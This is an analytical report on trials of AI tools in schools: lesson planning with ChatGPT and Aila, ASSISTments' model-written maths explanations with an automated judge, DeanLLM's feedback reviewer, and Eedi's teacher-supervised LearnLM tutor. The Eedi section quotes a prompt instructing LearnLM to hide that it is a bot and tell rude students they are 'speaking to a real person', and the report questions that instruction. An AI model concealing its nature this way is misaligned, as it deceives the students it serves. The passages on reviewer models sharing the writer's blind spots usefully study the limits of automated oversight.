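Few of these teachers used ChatGPT to draft a whole lesson. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers typically used it for about a third of the lessons, mostly for quizzes or activity ideas. Many already had slides and worksheets from their departments.

Aila, the lesson assistant from England's curriculum body, Oak National Academy, is designed for planning lessons from scratch. According to Oak's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, it retrieves similar lessons from Oak's collection and uses a language model, GPT-4o at the time, to help the teacher write a new one. NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* (2026), published in October, evaluates it in a trial with teachers of pupils aged seven to 11. The trial involved 464 teachers in 108 schools,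 according to EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. Teachers in the Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the comparison group, who could use any other AI tool.

That saving is surprisingly large for how little the teachers used Aila. EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that they used it for about 7% of lessons in an average week. For a primary teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two, and each would have to save nearly half an hour. This is possible for a lesson on an unfamiliar topic, but the teachers recorded their own hours and knew which group they were in, which could have biased the result. The trial's estimate is still far more credible than Oak's early one. Booth, in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*, reported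 that research with about 60 teachers had found a saving of three and a half hours a week, which is more than the three hours and 19 minutes that the trial's comparison group spent on preparation altogether.

Using AI doesn't always reduce teachers' hours. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reported a study in which half of teachers said AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had given them more work.

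In both trials, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved the most time. Poet and Aston point out that checking for accuracy may be a bigger task for these teachers. They may have saved more time because the model replaced more of their work or because they checked less of its output, and a diary of hours can't show which. The same doubt applies to special educators who teach several subjects.

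### What the judges of quality looked for

Both evaluations concluded that the time saved did not cost quality. For the ChatGPT trial, Roy, Aston and colleagues set out the method in a study plan, also titled *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*. A panel of five science teachers, who did not know which lessons had involved ChatGPT, would score each lesson out of five on four criteria:

- how clear the resources were
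- how far the activities engaged students and checked their understanding
- whether the lesson suited the age and ability of the class
- whether the science was accurate and of good quality

The panel would then discuss the lessons and rank them from best to worst.

The plan was to rank 40 lessons, but teachers sent in fewer than the researchers had hoped. Miller, in *History with HAL 9000*, a commentary by the director of a school research centre, gives the final number as 15 from each group. A standard approximation shows how little a comparison of that size can detect. Let p be the chance that a random lesson from the better group ranks above a random lesson from the other, so that p = 0.5 means no difference. With N lessons split equally, a ranking test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level when

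N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (3 × (p − 0.5)²).

For N = 30, p is about 0.8, so the better group's lessons would have to win four out of five such comparisons before the researchers could expect to notice a difference. If they won three out of five, which a school would surely care about, the test would need about 260 lessons. Poet and Aston are rightly cautious about the result, and add that teachers chose which lessons to send and probably sent their best. EEF's "high" security rating applies to the time saved.

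The panel also judged the finished lessons, after teachers had checked and changed ChatGPT's output. The result therefore supports teacher-edited drafts but isn't evidence about unedited ones. The panel questioned the science in three cases, but the researchers found no error in the ChatGPT transcripts.

None of the four criteria mentions disability, language or marginalised groups. "Ability" comes closest, and a judge could mark down a worksheet that was too hard for a low-attaining class. But a lesson pitched at the right level for the class can still exclude a pupil who can't read the worksheet. Roy, Aston and colleagues cite a government consultation in which people named help for pupils with special educational needs as a benefit of generative AI, but they did not ask the panel to look for such help.

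Other studies have the same gap. Sarkar (2025) asked educators to compare AI and human lesson plans in pairs on relevance, overall quality and the usefulness of the warm-up, main task and cool-down. In its summary of the Aila trial, EEF calls the resources "no worse" but doesn't give the judges' criteria. In *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise?*, Benton reports that Aila's lesson plans were generally high-quality, but the judges were teachers who already used Aila.

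A content analysis would test this more directly by counting how many lessons in each group had captions, simpler texts or another way to take part in a practical, and how many included people from marginalised groups in their examples and sources. Researchers can't get those counts from a rank from 1 to 30. If some teachers saved time by leaving out adaptations they would normally make, their diaries would show the time saved, and the panel might well see no loss of quality.

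ChatGPT may also help teachers tailor their teaching to their pupils. Of the teachers in the ChatGPT group who answered a final survey, 42% agreed that it had done so, while about a fifth disagreed. Some used it to simplify texts or write extra questions on a weak area, which they might not otherwise have had time to do. Neither trial measured what pupils learned. According to EEF's summary of *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, robust evidence on disadvantaged pupils is limited.

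EEF's next trial could provide better evidence because it includes lesson observations as well as samples of materials. EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes the trial, which is set in colleges in England from February to May 2027. Eligible departments include those that teach students retaking English and maths exams, many of whom have struggled at school.

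### One lesson from draft to classroom

Suppose a teacher of ten-year-olds wants a science lesson on dissolving. One boy in the class has hearing loss and lip-reads, and one girl reads at the level of an eight-year-old. The teacher selects the year group, subject and topic in Aila, and the tool suggests a National Curriculum objective and then some activities. The table shows how she edits an invented draft.

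| Part of the lesson | The model's draft | The teacher's edit | Who can decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Explain how salt dissolves, and how to separate a mixture of sand and salt | She removes the sand, because the class missed the lesson on filtering | The teacher |
| Practical | Pupils leave salt water in a dish and look for crystals ten minutes later | She moves the crystals to later in the week, because the water needs days to evaporate | The model could correct the time, but the teacher has to find a new slot |
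| Quiz feedback | "The salt dissolves. It does not melt." | She adds that melting takes heat, while dissolving takes a liquid | The model, if she asks for feedback on each wrong answer |
| Reading sheet | A dense page of text | She asks for a version for a reading age of eight, and puts back the word "evaporate", which the quiz uses | The model can rewrite it, and the teacher checks what it removed |
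| Demonstration | The teacher explains while she stirs | She stirs in silence, then faces the class and explains | The teacher |

In the ChatGPT trial, the model's usual style was too dense for many pupils, but asking it to write for a specific reading age worked. Few of the teachers asked for changes to a draft, though, so a teacher who accepted the first version of this lesson would have been fairly typical.

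The demonstration is harder to delegate. The guide in that trial included an instruction not to enter pupils' personal data, so this teacher can't paste in the boy's records. She can ask in general terms how to include a pupil with hearing loss, and a good model will suggest captions and a seat near the front. Those suggestions won't account for the fact that this boy follows speech by watching her face, so he can't watch the beaker at the same time.

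A panel using the four criteria would probably notice the impossible timing and might notice the thin feedback, but it could not know about the missed lesson on filtering. Miller notes that the judges in the ChatGPT trial had to assess only the written resources, without imagining how the teacher would deliver them. The silent demonstration might not appear in those resources, so the panel could give the same score whether or not the boy could follow the lesson.

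## Explanations in ASSISTments, with automated checks and limited human review

ASSISTments, an American maths platform, has tested AI-written help on tens of thousands of students. No one person could know all of them, as a teacher knows a class, or read everything a model writes for them, so the platform's researchers split the checking among a few experts, a language model and, to a small extent, the students. A student who is stuck can ask for an explanation, the platform's name for a worked solution. Teachers used to write all of these.

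### How an explanation reaches a student

Worden and Heffernan (2026), in *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing*, describe the process for students in grades 6 to 8, aged roughly 11 to 14:

1. Former teachers, curriculum designers and doctoral students write a prompt, read what the model produces and revise the prompt.
2. The model writes explanations, or short feedback messages for students who have given a wrong answer.
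3. A language model acts as judge and screens the results.
4. People review a limited number of them.
5. ASSISTments stores the material. When a student needs help, the platform chooses at random between the model's text, a teacher's text and nothing.

Most of the experts' effort goes into the prompt, where one improvement affects every explanation, as in PromptHive. The writing costs about five cents an item. Worden and Heffernan don't report the share of items that people read, the number of faults those readers found or the share of faults the judge detects, so the error rate after review is unknown.

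Each explanation comes with a warning and a button for reporting problems, so students are the last safeguard. The button probably catches few errors. Li and colleagues' learners rarely reported planted errors, and students in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) had similar trouble spotting errors in physics feedback. The model's feedback was correct in 51 of 64 cases. On the problem with the most ratings, students rated correct feedback 4.3 out of 5 for correctness and incorrect feedback 4.0. Only nine of them had received incorrect feedback, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, however, learners found maths feedback less useful when more of it was wrong. Learners may notice when a system is often wrong but still miss an isolated error, which is the kind that gets past a reasonably good check.

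### Faulty explanations with the right answer

The first ASSISTments explanations needed a lot of checking. In 2022, researchers had GPT-3.5 either condense chats between students and tutors into advice or imitate a few sample explanations. The first method produced valid explanations 43% of the time and the second 10%. Wang, Prihar and Heffernan (2023), in *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models in Generating Mathematics Explanations*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4, and 31 of 33 explanations were valid, as were 96 of 100 in a later, larger study of randomly chosen problems.

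In the larger study, the prompt gave GPT-4 the correct answer along with the question. All four faulty explanations reached that answer, but they were badly worded or didn't use the method the problem specified. A program that compared final answers would have passed all four, and so would a self-consistency check.

Ten people with strong maths skills then rated the 100 GPT-4 explanations and 100 by teachers, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.3 out of 5 and the teachers' averaged 3.7. Afterwards, raters said they had not rigorously checked every explanation for mistakes, and many had treated length as a sign of quality. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4's explanations are often convincing enough for readers to overlook an error. Human reviewers therefore need to be told to work through the steps, because they may not do so if they are only asked for an opinion.

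### What the trials found

Haim, Worden and Heffernan (2024), in *The Effectiveness of AI Generated, on-Demand Assistance Within Online Learning Platforms*, set out to compare generated explanations with no support and with teachers' explanations. Tithi and colleagues, in their review of research on hints, report that the generated explanations did better than no support and matched the teachers'. They call it a GPT-3 trial, but the trial's own abstract opens with the release of GPT-4. Which model was used matters because most of the early GPT-3.5 explanations were invalid. If an equally weak model wrote the explanations in the trial, much of the result is due to whoever selected them.

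A 2025 trial added self-verification, in which a model checks an explanation for mistakes before any student sees it. Unlike self-consistency, this method can check the working as well as the final answer. Tithi and colleagues report that a GPT-4 check removed many error-prone explanations and that learning outcomes did not decline.

However, stable learning outcomes are weak evidence that a check works, because rare errors barely change an average. Suppose 96 of every 100 explanations raise a student's chance of solving the next problem by 5 percentage points, and the other four are faulty and lower it by 10. The average gain is 4.4 points. A perfect check would raise it to 5, but a trial would need a very large number of students to detect that difference, even though each student who read a faulty explanation was worse off.

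Worden and Heffernan report that their three trials included a total of 50,000 students and 250,000 observations. The model's explanations and feedback were both better than none, and they found no reliable difference between the model's text and the teachers'. With so many students, a large difference would probably have shown up.

In one trial, students who received AI feedback were 16% more likely to correct their answer and 7% more likely to succeed on the next problem. Worden and Heffernan don't say whether these are relative or percentage-point gains, and they give no baseline. The percentages could also be changes in odds, which is what logistic regression produces, and they used it for part of their analysis. The table shows what each reading would mean if half the students succeeded without feedback.

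| Reading | Correct their answer | Succeed on the next problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain | 50% to 58% | 50% to 53.5% |
| Percentage-point gain | 50% to 66% | 50% to 57% |
| Gain in odds | 50% to 54% | 50% to 52% |

"16% more likely" normally means a relative gain, but the wording is ambiguous. The result for the next problem is better evidence of learning, because feedback can help a student fix the current answer by nearly revealing it. On any of the three readings, the benefit on the next problem is about two to seven extra students per hundred.

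### Live feedback and the cost of telling too much

ASSISTments can store feedback for numerical answers in advance, but not for answers in a student's own words. Students have submitted about 50 million such answers, and only 2% received any feedback, often two or three days later. Worden and Heffernan therefore tested live feedback with 11 teachers and 322 students. They used a crossover design, in which the same students receive different treatments at different times. GPT-4o wrote short, long and affective feedback. Affective feedback encourages the student and says little about the maths. A separate model, trained on teachers' comments, wrote a fourth kind.

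Only the affective feedback consistently helped students on both the next problem and later ones. The other kinds had little effect or did harm by giving away so much that students had no work left to do.

In one of Worden and Heffernan's examples, a bakery used 560 kg of sugar last month and 30% more this month, so it used 728 kg this month. A student who answers 168 has found 30% of 560 but forgotten to add it to the original amount. One who answers 590 has added 30 kg and may not understand percentages. If the feedback to the first student is "30% of 560 is 168, and 560 + 168 = 728", every number is right, so a judge that looks only for false statements would approve it. But that feedback leaves the student nothing to do, and a reminder to reread the question might have been enough.

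The study was small, and the result surprised the researchers because students are thought to ignore encouragement from software. A much larger test was due to start in autumn 2026, with live feedback for about 500 teachers, half of those on the platform, for the whole school year.

### How well a model reviews feedback

The ASSISTments results don't reveal how good the automated judge is. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, measured this directly for university computing assignments. DeanLLM reads the assignment, the student's work and a model's feedback, and scores the feedback on 16 dimensions. The system can then release the feedback, ask for a new version or choose the best of several. The dimensions fall into three groups:

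- Six rate the content from 0 to 2. They cover fit with the assignment's goals, specificity, tone, strengths, weaknesses and clarity.
- Seven record, yes or no, what kind of feedback it is. It may explain the goal, the student's current performance or the next step, and it may concern the task, the process, the student's self-management or the student as a person.
- Three record, yes or no, whether the feedback contradicts the assignment or the student's work, itself, or known facts. The researchers call these hallucinations.

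Eight models wrote 200 pieces of feedback on artificial assignments modelled on real ones, and three researchers scored them. Qian and colleagues then compared automated reviewers with these experts, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On content, models that received only a prompt scored between −0.02 and 0.08. Adding examples to the prompt made no real difference. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 100 pieces of feedback with the experts' scores, and its kappa for content rose to 0.32. The experts' own kappa for content was 0.49.

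Across all 16 dimensions, the fine-tuned model reached 0.69 and the experts 0.66. This doesn't show that the model is as good as an expert, because the experts' figure comes from only 16 practice pieces, which they scored before discussing their disagreements.

The prompted GPT-4.1 matched the experts' hallucination labels 80.7% of the time, but chance alone would give about 78% agreement. Most labels are "no", so a reviewer that approves nearly everything is usually right. Qian and colleagues don't list detection rates, but their figures for accuracy, kappa and F1 (a score that combines misses with false alarms) fit only one set of counts. The test covered 300 labels, three for each of 100 pieces of feedback, and the experts had marked 62 as hallucinations.

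| Automated reviewer | Accuracy | Kappa | Hallucinations caught, of 62 | False alarms, of 238 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 80.7% | 0.12 | 5 (8%) | 1 |
| o3-pro, prompt with examples | 86.0% | 0.43 | 20 (32%) | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on scores | 81.3% | 0.36 | 25 (40%) | 19 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on scores with explanations | 63.3% | 0.24 | 46 (74%) | 94 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on both | 50.7% | 0.17 | 57 (92%) | 143 |

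Qian and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on scores alone as their automated reviewer, but it missed 60% of the hallucinations. The version with the lowest accuracy caught almost all of them, but it raised so many false alarms that an expert would still have to read most of the feedback. A school that wants to send doubtful items to a person should therefore choose a reviewer by its detection rate and the number of items it flags, and ignore overall accuracy. The comparison may also overstate o3-pro's performance, because the experts could consult hallucination labels from o3 and o3-pro before they decided.

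When the experts gave feedback a high score on one dimension, they also tended to give it high scores on others, while the model's scores on different dimensions were almost unrelated. Qian and colleagues see the model's separate scoring as an advantage for safety checks, since a warm tone can't raise the score for accuracy, but they accept that a model may miss whether the parts work together as advice to a student. The model's content scores averaged between 91 and 99 out of 100 for every tutor, which left them little room to vary together, so generous marking may explain part of the apparent difference in judgement.

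DeanLLM's score for educational effectiveness conflicts with the live ASSISTments results. The formula weights feedback on next steps, process and self-management at 0.4 each, feedback on the task at 0.2, and comments about the student as a person at zero. Encouragement of that last kind was the only feedback that consistently helped in the crossover study. A system that used the formula to choose between messages would have chosen longer advice instead. University programmers may need different feedback from twelve-year-olds, but a model can faithfully apply a reasonable rubric and still choose the wrong feedback for the students.

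### Whether a model can review a model

The first argument for automated review is that human reviewers don't reliably check every explanation. Wang and colleagues' raters were strong in maths and had only 200 explanations to read, but they still didn't check them all. A model can apply the same questions to the five-thousandth explanation as to the first. Checking can also be easier than writing, especially when the reviewer has an answer key or is a stronger model than the writer. In the DeanLLM test, reasoning models found more hallucinations than GPT-4.1 did with the same prompts.

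The main danger is that writer and reviewer share a blind spot. A model that confuses independent events with mutually exclusive ones will write a faulty explanation and then find nothing wrong with it. If e is again the share of faulty drafts, c the share of those faults that come from a shared misconception, and d the detection rate for the rest, the residual error rate is

e × [c + (1 − c) × (1 − d)].

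If 10% of drafts are faulty and the reviewer catches 80% of the faults, 2% of the drafts remain faulty. But if 30% of the faults come from a misconception the reviewer shares, and the reviewer catches none of those, 4.4% of the drafts remain faulty. Rereading by the same reviewer can't reduce this below 3%. A test with randomly planted slips wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reviewer would do well on slips of that sort.

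DeanLLM's results neither confirm nor rule out a blind spot of this kind. The reviewer, a version of GPT-4.1, rated 99% of GPT-4.1's own feedback free of hallucinations, compared with 99.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.5% for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. These scores show no obvious bias toward its own model family. But a reviewer that misses more than half of the hallucinations in a test can't establish that a tutor is 99% reliable. Current models probably catch many more of these errors than the 2025 models did, but they also write the drafts now, and the remaining errors may be ones that both the writer and the reviewer miss.

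A reviewing model from a different company may help, although models learn from much of the same text. Human labels are a better remedy because they add information that the writing model lacks, and they can also train a checker that isn't a language model. For *Scalable Human–AI Workflow for Middle School Math Question Creation*, a poster from April 2026, GPT-4 wrote 5,634 multiple-choice questions and educators sorted them into usable, fixable and hopeless. A simpler program then learned to sort the questions using 376 features of the text and teaching. It was 92% accurate at removing hopeless questions and 82% accurate at telling usable ones from fixable ones. As with DeanLLM, accuracy alone can mislead. If only 8% of the questions were hopeless, a program that kept all of them would also be 92% accurate.

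The evidence supports using a model to remove some drafts before people review the rest, but not using its approval in place of human review. Qian and colleagues recommend regular human audits and clear rules for escalating feedback that fails a check. An audit has to include some of the drafts the model approved, because the model will miss errors that come from a misconception it shares with the model that wrote them.

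### Students with disabilities

None of these studies reported results for students with disabilities. Worden and Heffernan found larger gains among students who knew less maths, which is encouraging for those who start out behind. But a long written explanation is more likely to help a student who is behind because of missed lessons than one who is behind because dyslexia makes the textbook hard to read.

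No student saw any of DeanLLM's feedback, and none of its 16 dimensions covers screen readers or working memory load. Clarity is the closest, but nearly all the feedback scored well on it because models write fluently.

ASSISTments may already have enough students to fill part of this gap. About one in six US public school students receives special education, so if its 50,000 participants are similar, about 8,000 of them receive it. With schools' permission, researchers could match the existing trial results to special education records and see whether the generated explanations helped those students too.

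## The Eedi trial, where an expert approves every message

In the British chat trial with the error about highest common factors, a qualified teacher read every message before the student did, whereas people at ASSISTments read only some of the explanations a model writes. Eedi and Google DeepMind ran the trial for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools, and reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, but they published unusually full details of what the teachers changed.

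### How a supervised session worked

The students already used Eedi's maths platform for an hour a week in class, working through short units of multiple-choice questions. They got help if they answered a unit's first question wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to hints that Eedi had written in advance and 74 to tutoring by chat. Each time a student in the tutoring group needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and a tutor supervising LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. One student could therefore have both kinds of session, and the same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, gave both.

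In a supervised session, LearnLM drafted each message and the tutor approved it, edited it or wrote a replacement. Tutors had to revise a draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. Students had agreed that their tutors might use AI, but they saw the same screen in both kinds of session and didn't know when it was being used. The prompt included an instruction not to reveal that LearnLM was a bot, and a sample reply reminding rude students that they were "speaking to a real person". That reply is at least partly true when a teacher approves every message, but a school that kept the prompt and dropped the review would be lying to its students.

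LearnLM had an easier task than a general chatbot. Each Eedi question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer matches a known misconception. The prompt gave LearnLM the question, the student's choice, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer. In a sample prompt, the student has to evaluate 2r² − 4r when r = −2, and LearnLM receives the full working, 2 × 4 + 8 = 16. It only has to ask a short question that helps the student find the mistake. The researchers accept that the trial provides little evidence about subjects such as history, where answers are less clear-cut. It also provides little evidence about a maths chatbot that accepts any homework question, because that chatbot would have no checked answer to work from.

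In The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds*, Eedi's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, instead credited the model's success to detailed information about what each student had studied over the previous 20 weeks. The published prompt contains little of this information. It turns the student's year group and predicted quiz score into instructions such as "Use brief, simple language". The prediction may draw on the student's history, but LearnLM had no record of earlier tutoring sessions.

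### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. Counting edits of one or two characters as approvals raises the approval rate to 76.4%. Eedi reported that rate as 82.3% in its press release, possibly by mistake, because 82.3% is also the share of edits that changed more than ten characters.

The researchers sorted the edits by their main purpose. The numbers of drafts below follow from the published percentages.

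| Purpose of the edit | Share of edits | Drafts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | about 410 | The student has the right answer and LearnLM asks why it is right. The tutor gives the reason instead. |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | about 311 | LearnLM asks what subtracting 0 from 20 means on a graph. The tutor asks how many students are in the class. |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | about 181 | The tutor changes "Okay" to "Great". |

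Most pacing edits let a student move on. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the student had understood, a problem that all five interviewed tutors raised. Some students became so frustrated that they lost interest in the question. The prompt contributed to this by allowing LearnLM to "dig deeper" after a right answer, in case the student had guessed. Similarly, most of the smallest edits removed emojis, and the prompt had instructed LearnLM to use "a creative variety" of them. An expert who revised the prompt, as the PromptHive experts did, could have prevented many of these edits.

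Other edits depended on knowledge that no prompt could supply in advance. A tutor has to judge whether a student has guessed or is bored. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of them.

The pacing edits corrected pedagogical errors, which affected about 11% of all drafts, while the researchers recorded only five factual errors.

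### Where the five factual errors came from

The researchers report no harmful drafts and a factual error rate of 0.1%, or five in 3,617. They class only one of the five, the highest common factor error, as mathematical. It may have been a misquotation rather than a miscalculation, because LearnLM was repeating what it took to be the student's answer. Another draft included the Chinese word for "triangle". The other three misstated something in the exchange; one gave the student's answer as "Certain" when it was "Impossible". Giving a model a checked answer protects it against mathematical errors but not against misreporting what the student said.

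Tutors had edited all five of these drafts during the trial, which follows from how the researchers looked for errors. They describe an audit of the "full corpus" of drafts, but according to their methods section, they counted the drafts that tutors had approved unchanged and then examined the edited and rewritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro first sorted these by purpose, and two researchers refined the categories. Two tutors then checked each pair of original and edited messages and flagged anything false or harmful. The appendix describes the same procedure for every modified draft. Neither the methods section nor the appendices describe anyone rereading the 2,691 unchanged drafts for mistakes.

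The 0.1% figure is therefore the number of errors found in 926 drafts divided by a total of 3,617. It counts only errors that a tutor noticed and corrected. If a tutor missed an error and approved the draft, the error reached the student and was left out of the audit. The finding of no harmful content has the same limitation, although a teacher is much less likely to overlook an abusive message than a wrong number. Eedi's press release nevertheless calls the review "a full audit of all AI-generated messages".

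The number of missed errors depends on the tutors' detection rate, d. If tutors caught only the five recorded errors, the drafts contained 5/d errors, and 5/d − 5 of them reached students.

| Detection rate | Errors in all drafts | Error rate | Errors that reached students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 6 | 0.15% | about 1 |
| 45% | 11 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.7% | 20 |
| 10% | 50 | 1.4% | 45 |

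The 45% row matches the operators with a very reliable aid in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*. If the tutors were no better than those operators at catching errors, LearnLM's error rate was still only about 0.3%. For the rate to reach 2%, the tutors must have missed 67 of 72 errors, which is hard to believe of experienced maths teachers. LearnLM was probably very accurate in this setting, but the trial doesn't establish how accurate. It also doesn't estimate how many errors got past the tutors, and schools need that figure to judge how well review works.

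The error rate also depends on what counts as an error, and a broader definition, like the one in the Munich statistics study, would have given a higher rate. Tutors edited about 311 drafts for factual or contextual clarity, but at most five of these can have counted as factual errors. The distinction is reasonable, since the example in the table is confusing but not false.

Eedi and Google could still estimate how many of the unchanged messages contained errors, because the platform stored every draft. If a teacher read a random 300 of them and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. Reading all 2,691 would take about 28 hours at the 38 seconds per hint that Pardos and Bhandari measured. It might take longer, because the teacher would also need to read what the student had said.

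A future trial could directly measure how often tutors catch errors. The platform could occasionally show a tutor a draft with a known error, record whether the tutor approved it, and block the draft before it reached the student.

Even a very low error rate can add up with heavy use. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, an outside assessment that calls the trial the best study of its kind so far, estimates that a student would see about 12 errors a year, assuming 50 messages in every maths lesson, five lessons a week and no human supervision. Students in the trial received far fewer messages from LearnLM, an average of about 50 each over seven weeks. At that rate, most students would go a year without seeing any of the recorded types of error, but students at a school that replaced most of its maths teaching with chat would see closer to 12 errors.

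### Approval under time pressure

*Research Notes*, from Stanford University's SCALE initiative, interprets the results as a sign that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", citing the 76.4% approval rate. But LearnLM never worked on its own in this trial. The analysis of learning covers 467 supervised sessions, with about two tutor edits per session. A model can have most of its messages approved and still need help at some point in a typical conversation, usually when the student is ready to leave.

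An approval also means less if the tutor is rushed. Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose supporting several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. After the trial, the researchers tested this ability informally. Six tutors worked as usual while six others played students and started a new conversation every minute. Each test ended when the working tutor pressed a help button or left someone waiting for more than a minute.

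| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Length of a conversation | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Conversations per hour | 35 | 41 |
| Cost per conversation | £1.00 | £0.86 |

Supervising LearnLM let a tutor help only 16% more students, because each conversation took longer. Almost all of the 86p pays for the tutor, and LearnLM costs less than half a penny. AI drafting can therefore lower the cost of tutoring only slightly when an expert has to approve every message.

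A supervised session had about eight drafts, so a tutor handling 41 sessions an hour would review about 330 drafts, or one every 11 seconds. In that time, the tutor has to read the student's last message, judge the draft and make any edit. LearnLM's messages were usually a line long, so 11 seconds may be enough to notice a wrong number, but it leaves little time to consider whether a true and friendly question addresses the student's misunderstanding. The test measured workload, not accuracy. It pushed tutors until they couldn't cope, so a school that used the result as a staffing target would keep its tutors overloaded.

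The tutors also came to trust the system more. On average, their comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, and one said she was disappointed when a session came without suggestions. More trust is good if the drafts were reliable enough to justify it, but it can also lead to automation bias. The researchers report a single approval rate for all 17 tutors and all seven weeks, so readers can't see whether tutors edited less over time or whether some approved almost everything. Weekly approval rates for each tutor would be a simple way to look for warning signs.

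### What the students learned

The researchers measured three outcomes. The first was whether students, after receiving help, correctly answered the question they had got wrong. Students who failed again had two attempts at a new question on the same topic. The second outcome was whether they resolved the misconception, which meant getting the retry or either of these attempts right. The third was transfer, measured by whether students correctly answered the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic, if they attempted it on the same day. The table gives estimated success rates, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Under the researchers' statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

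| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | LearnLM minus human tutor, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on retry | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | +1.8 (−1.7 to +5.4) |
| Misconception resolved | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| Transfer to the next unit | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) | +5.5 (−1.4 to +12.4) |

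Students did much better on the retry after either kind of tutoring than after hints. The retry result is the weakest evidence of learning, because the student has just discussed the same question and would get it right a third of the time by guessing among the remaining options. Some students cancelled a tutoring session before the first message arrived, and the researchers counted these sessions as hints. Students who cancel may be less willing to work, which would make hints look less effective than they are.

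The transfer result attracted the most attention. The researchers call LearnLM's lead over human tutors "a clear advantage" and put the probability that it is real at 93.6%. But the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference or a small advantage for the human tutors. A conventional trial would need about 1,200 observations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.5 points. This one had 376 for human tutors and 328 for LearnLM. Eedi's claim that AI doubled the human tutors' effect is weaker still. It compares LearnLM's 10-point gain over hints with the human tutors' gain of about 4.5 points, but the interval for the human tutors' gain runs from −0.7 to 9.7, which makes the ratio too uncertain to mean much.

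LearnLM's results may also have benefited from differences in which students went on to the next unit. About 75% of the human tutors' sessions led to a same-day attempt at that unit, compared with 70% of LearnLM's. If longer conversations with LearnLM left slower students with no time for another unit, those who did attempt it would have been stronger on average. The gap between these percentages is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason for caution about LearnLM's 5.5-point lead.

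If the advantage is real, Eedi's *AI in Education #7* offers a plausible explanation. LearnLM was prompted to ask questions that led students to find their own mistakes, while human tutors tended to diagnose the problem and fix it quickly. The benefit may therefore come from slower questioning, which human tutors could also use. Several tutors said they had picked up ideas from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these ideas in their own sessions, the trial would understate the difference.

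### The missing comparison

The trial compared AI plus an expert with an expert alone. No students received LearnLM's drafts without review, so the trial can't show how much the expert added. Unreviewed LearnLM might have done just as well, because the tutors left most drafts alone. It might have done much worse, because students would have faced all the questioning that the tutors cut short. It might even have taught more, if some students whom tutors released early would have benefited from another question.

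The comparison with human tutors was also not quite equal. As a reader commented below No More Marking's article, LearnLM's messages got a second opinion, while the human tutors' own messages did not. It is fairer to say that the trial tested a way for teachers to work with AI. Tutor CoPilot reverses the roles, so the tutor leads and the model makes suggestions.

Other trials can't easily supply the missing group. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports on 1,763 students who used Gemini's Guided Learning, but the product, schools and trial length differ from Eedi's. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that emerging research points to a human tutor's involvement as a key factor. That is plausible, but testing it requires a trial that varies the human's involvement and keeps the model the same.

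Including an unreviewed group raises an ethical objection, because the experiment could expose a 13-year-old to a harmful message. Researchers could reduce the risk by having a tutor monitor each conversation and stop it if necessary, without editing the drafts. Comparing those students with a fully reviewed group would show how much the edits to pacing and tone contribute to learning.

### Who took part

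The appendix describes the five schools but contains little information about the students. The share of pupils eligible for free school meals, a common measure of poverty in England, ranged from 12% to 26% across the schools, compared with an average of 25.7% for secondary schools in England. The schools therefore ranged from affluent to about average. Between 2% and 11% of pupils spoke English as an additional language, below the national average. On Progress 8, which measures how far pupils advance during secondary school compared with others who started at a similar level, the schools ranged from the 5th to the 75th percentile.

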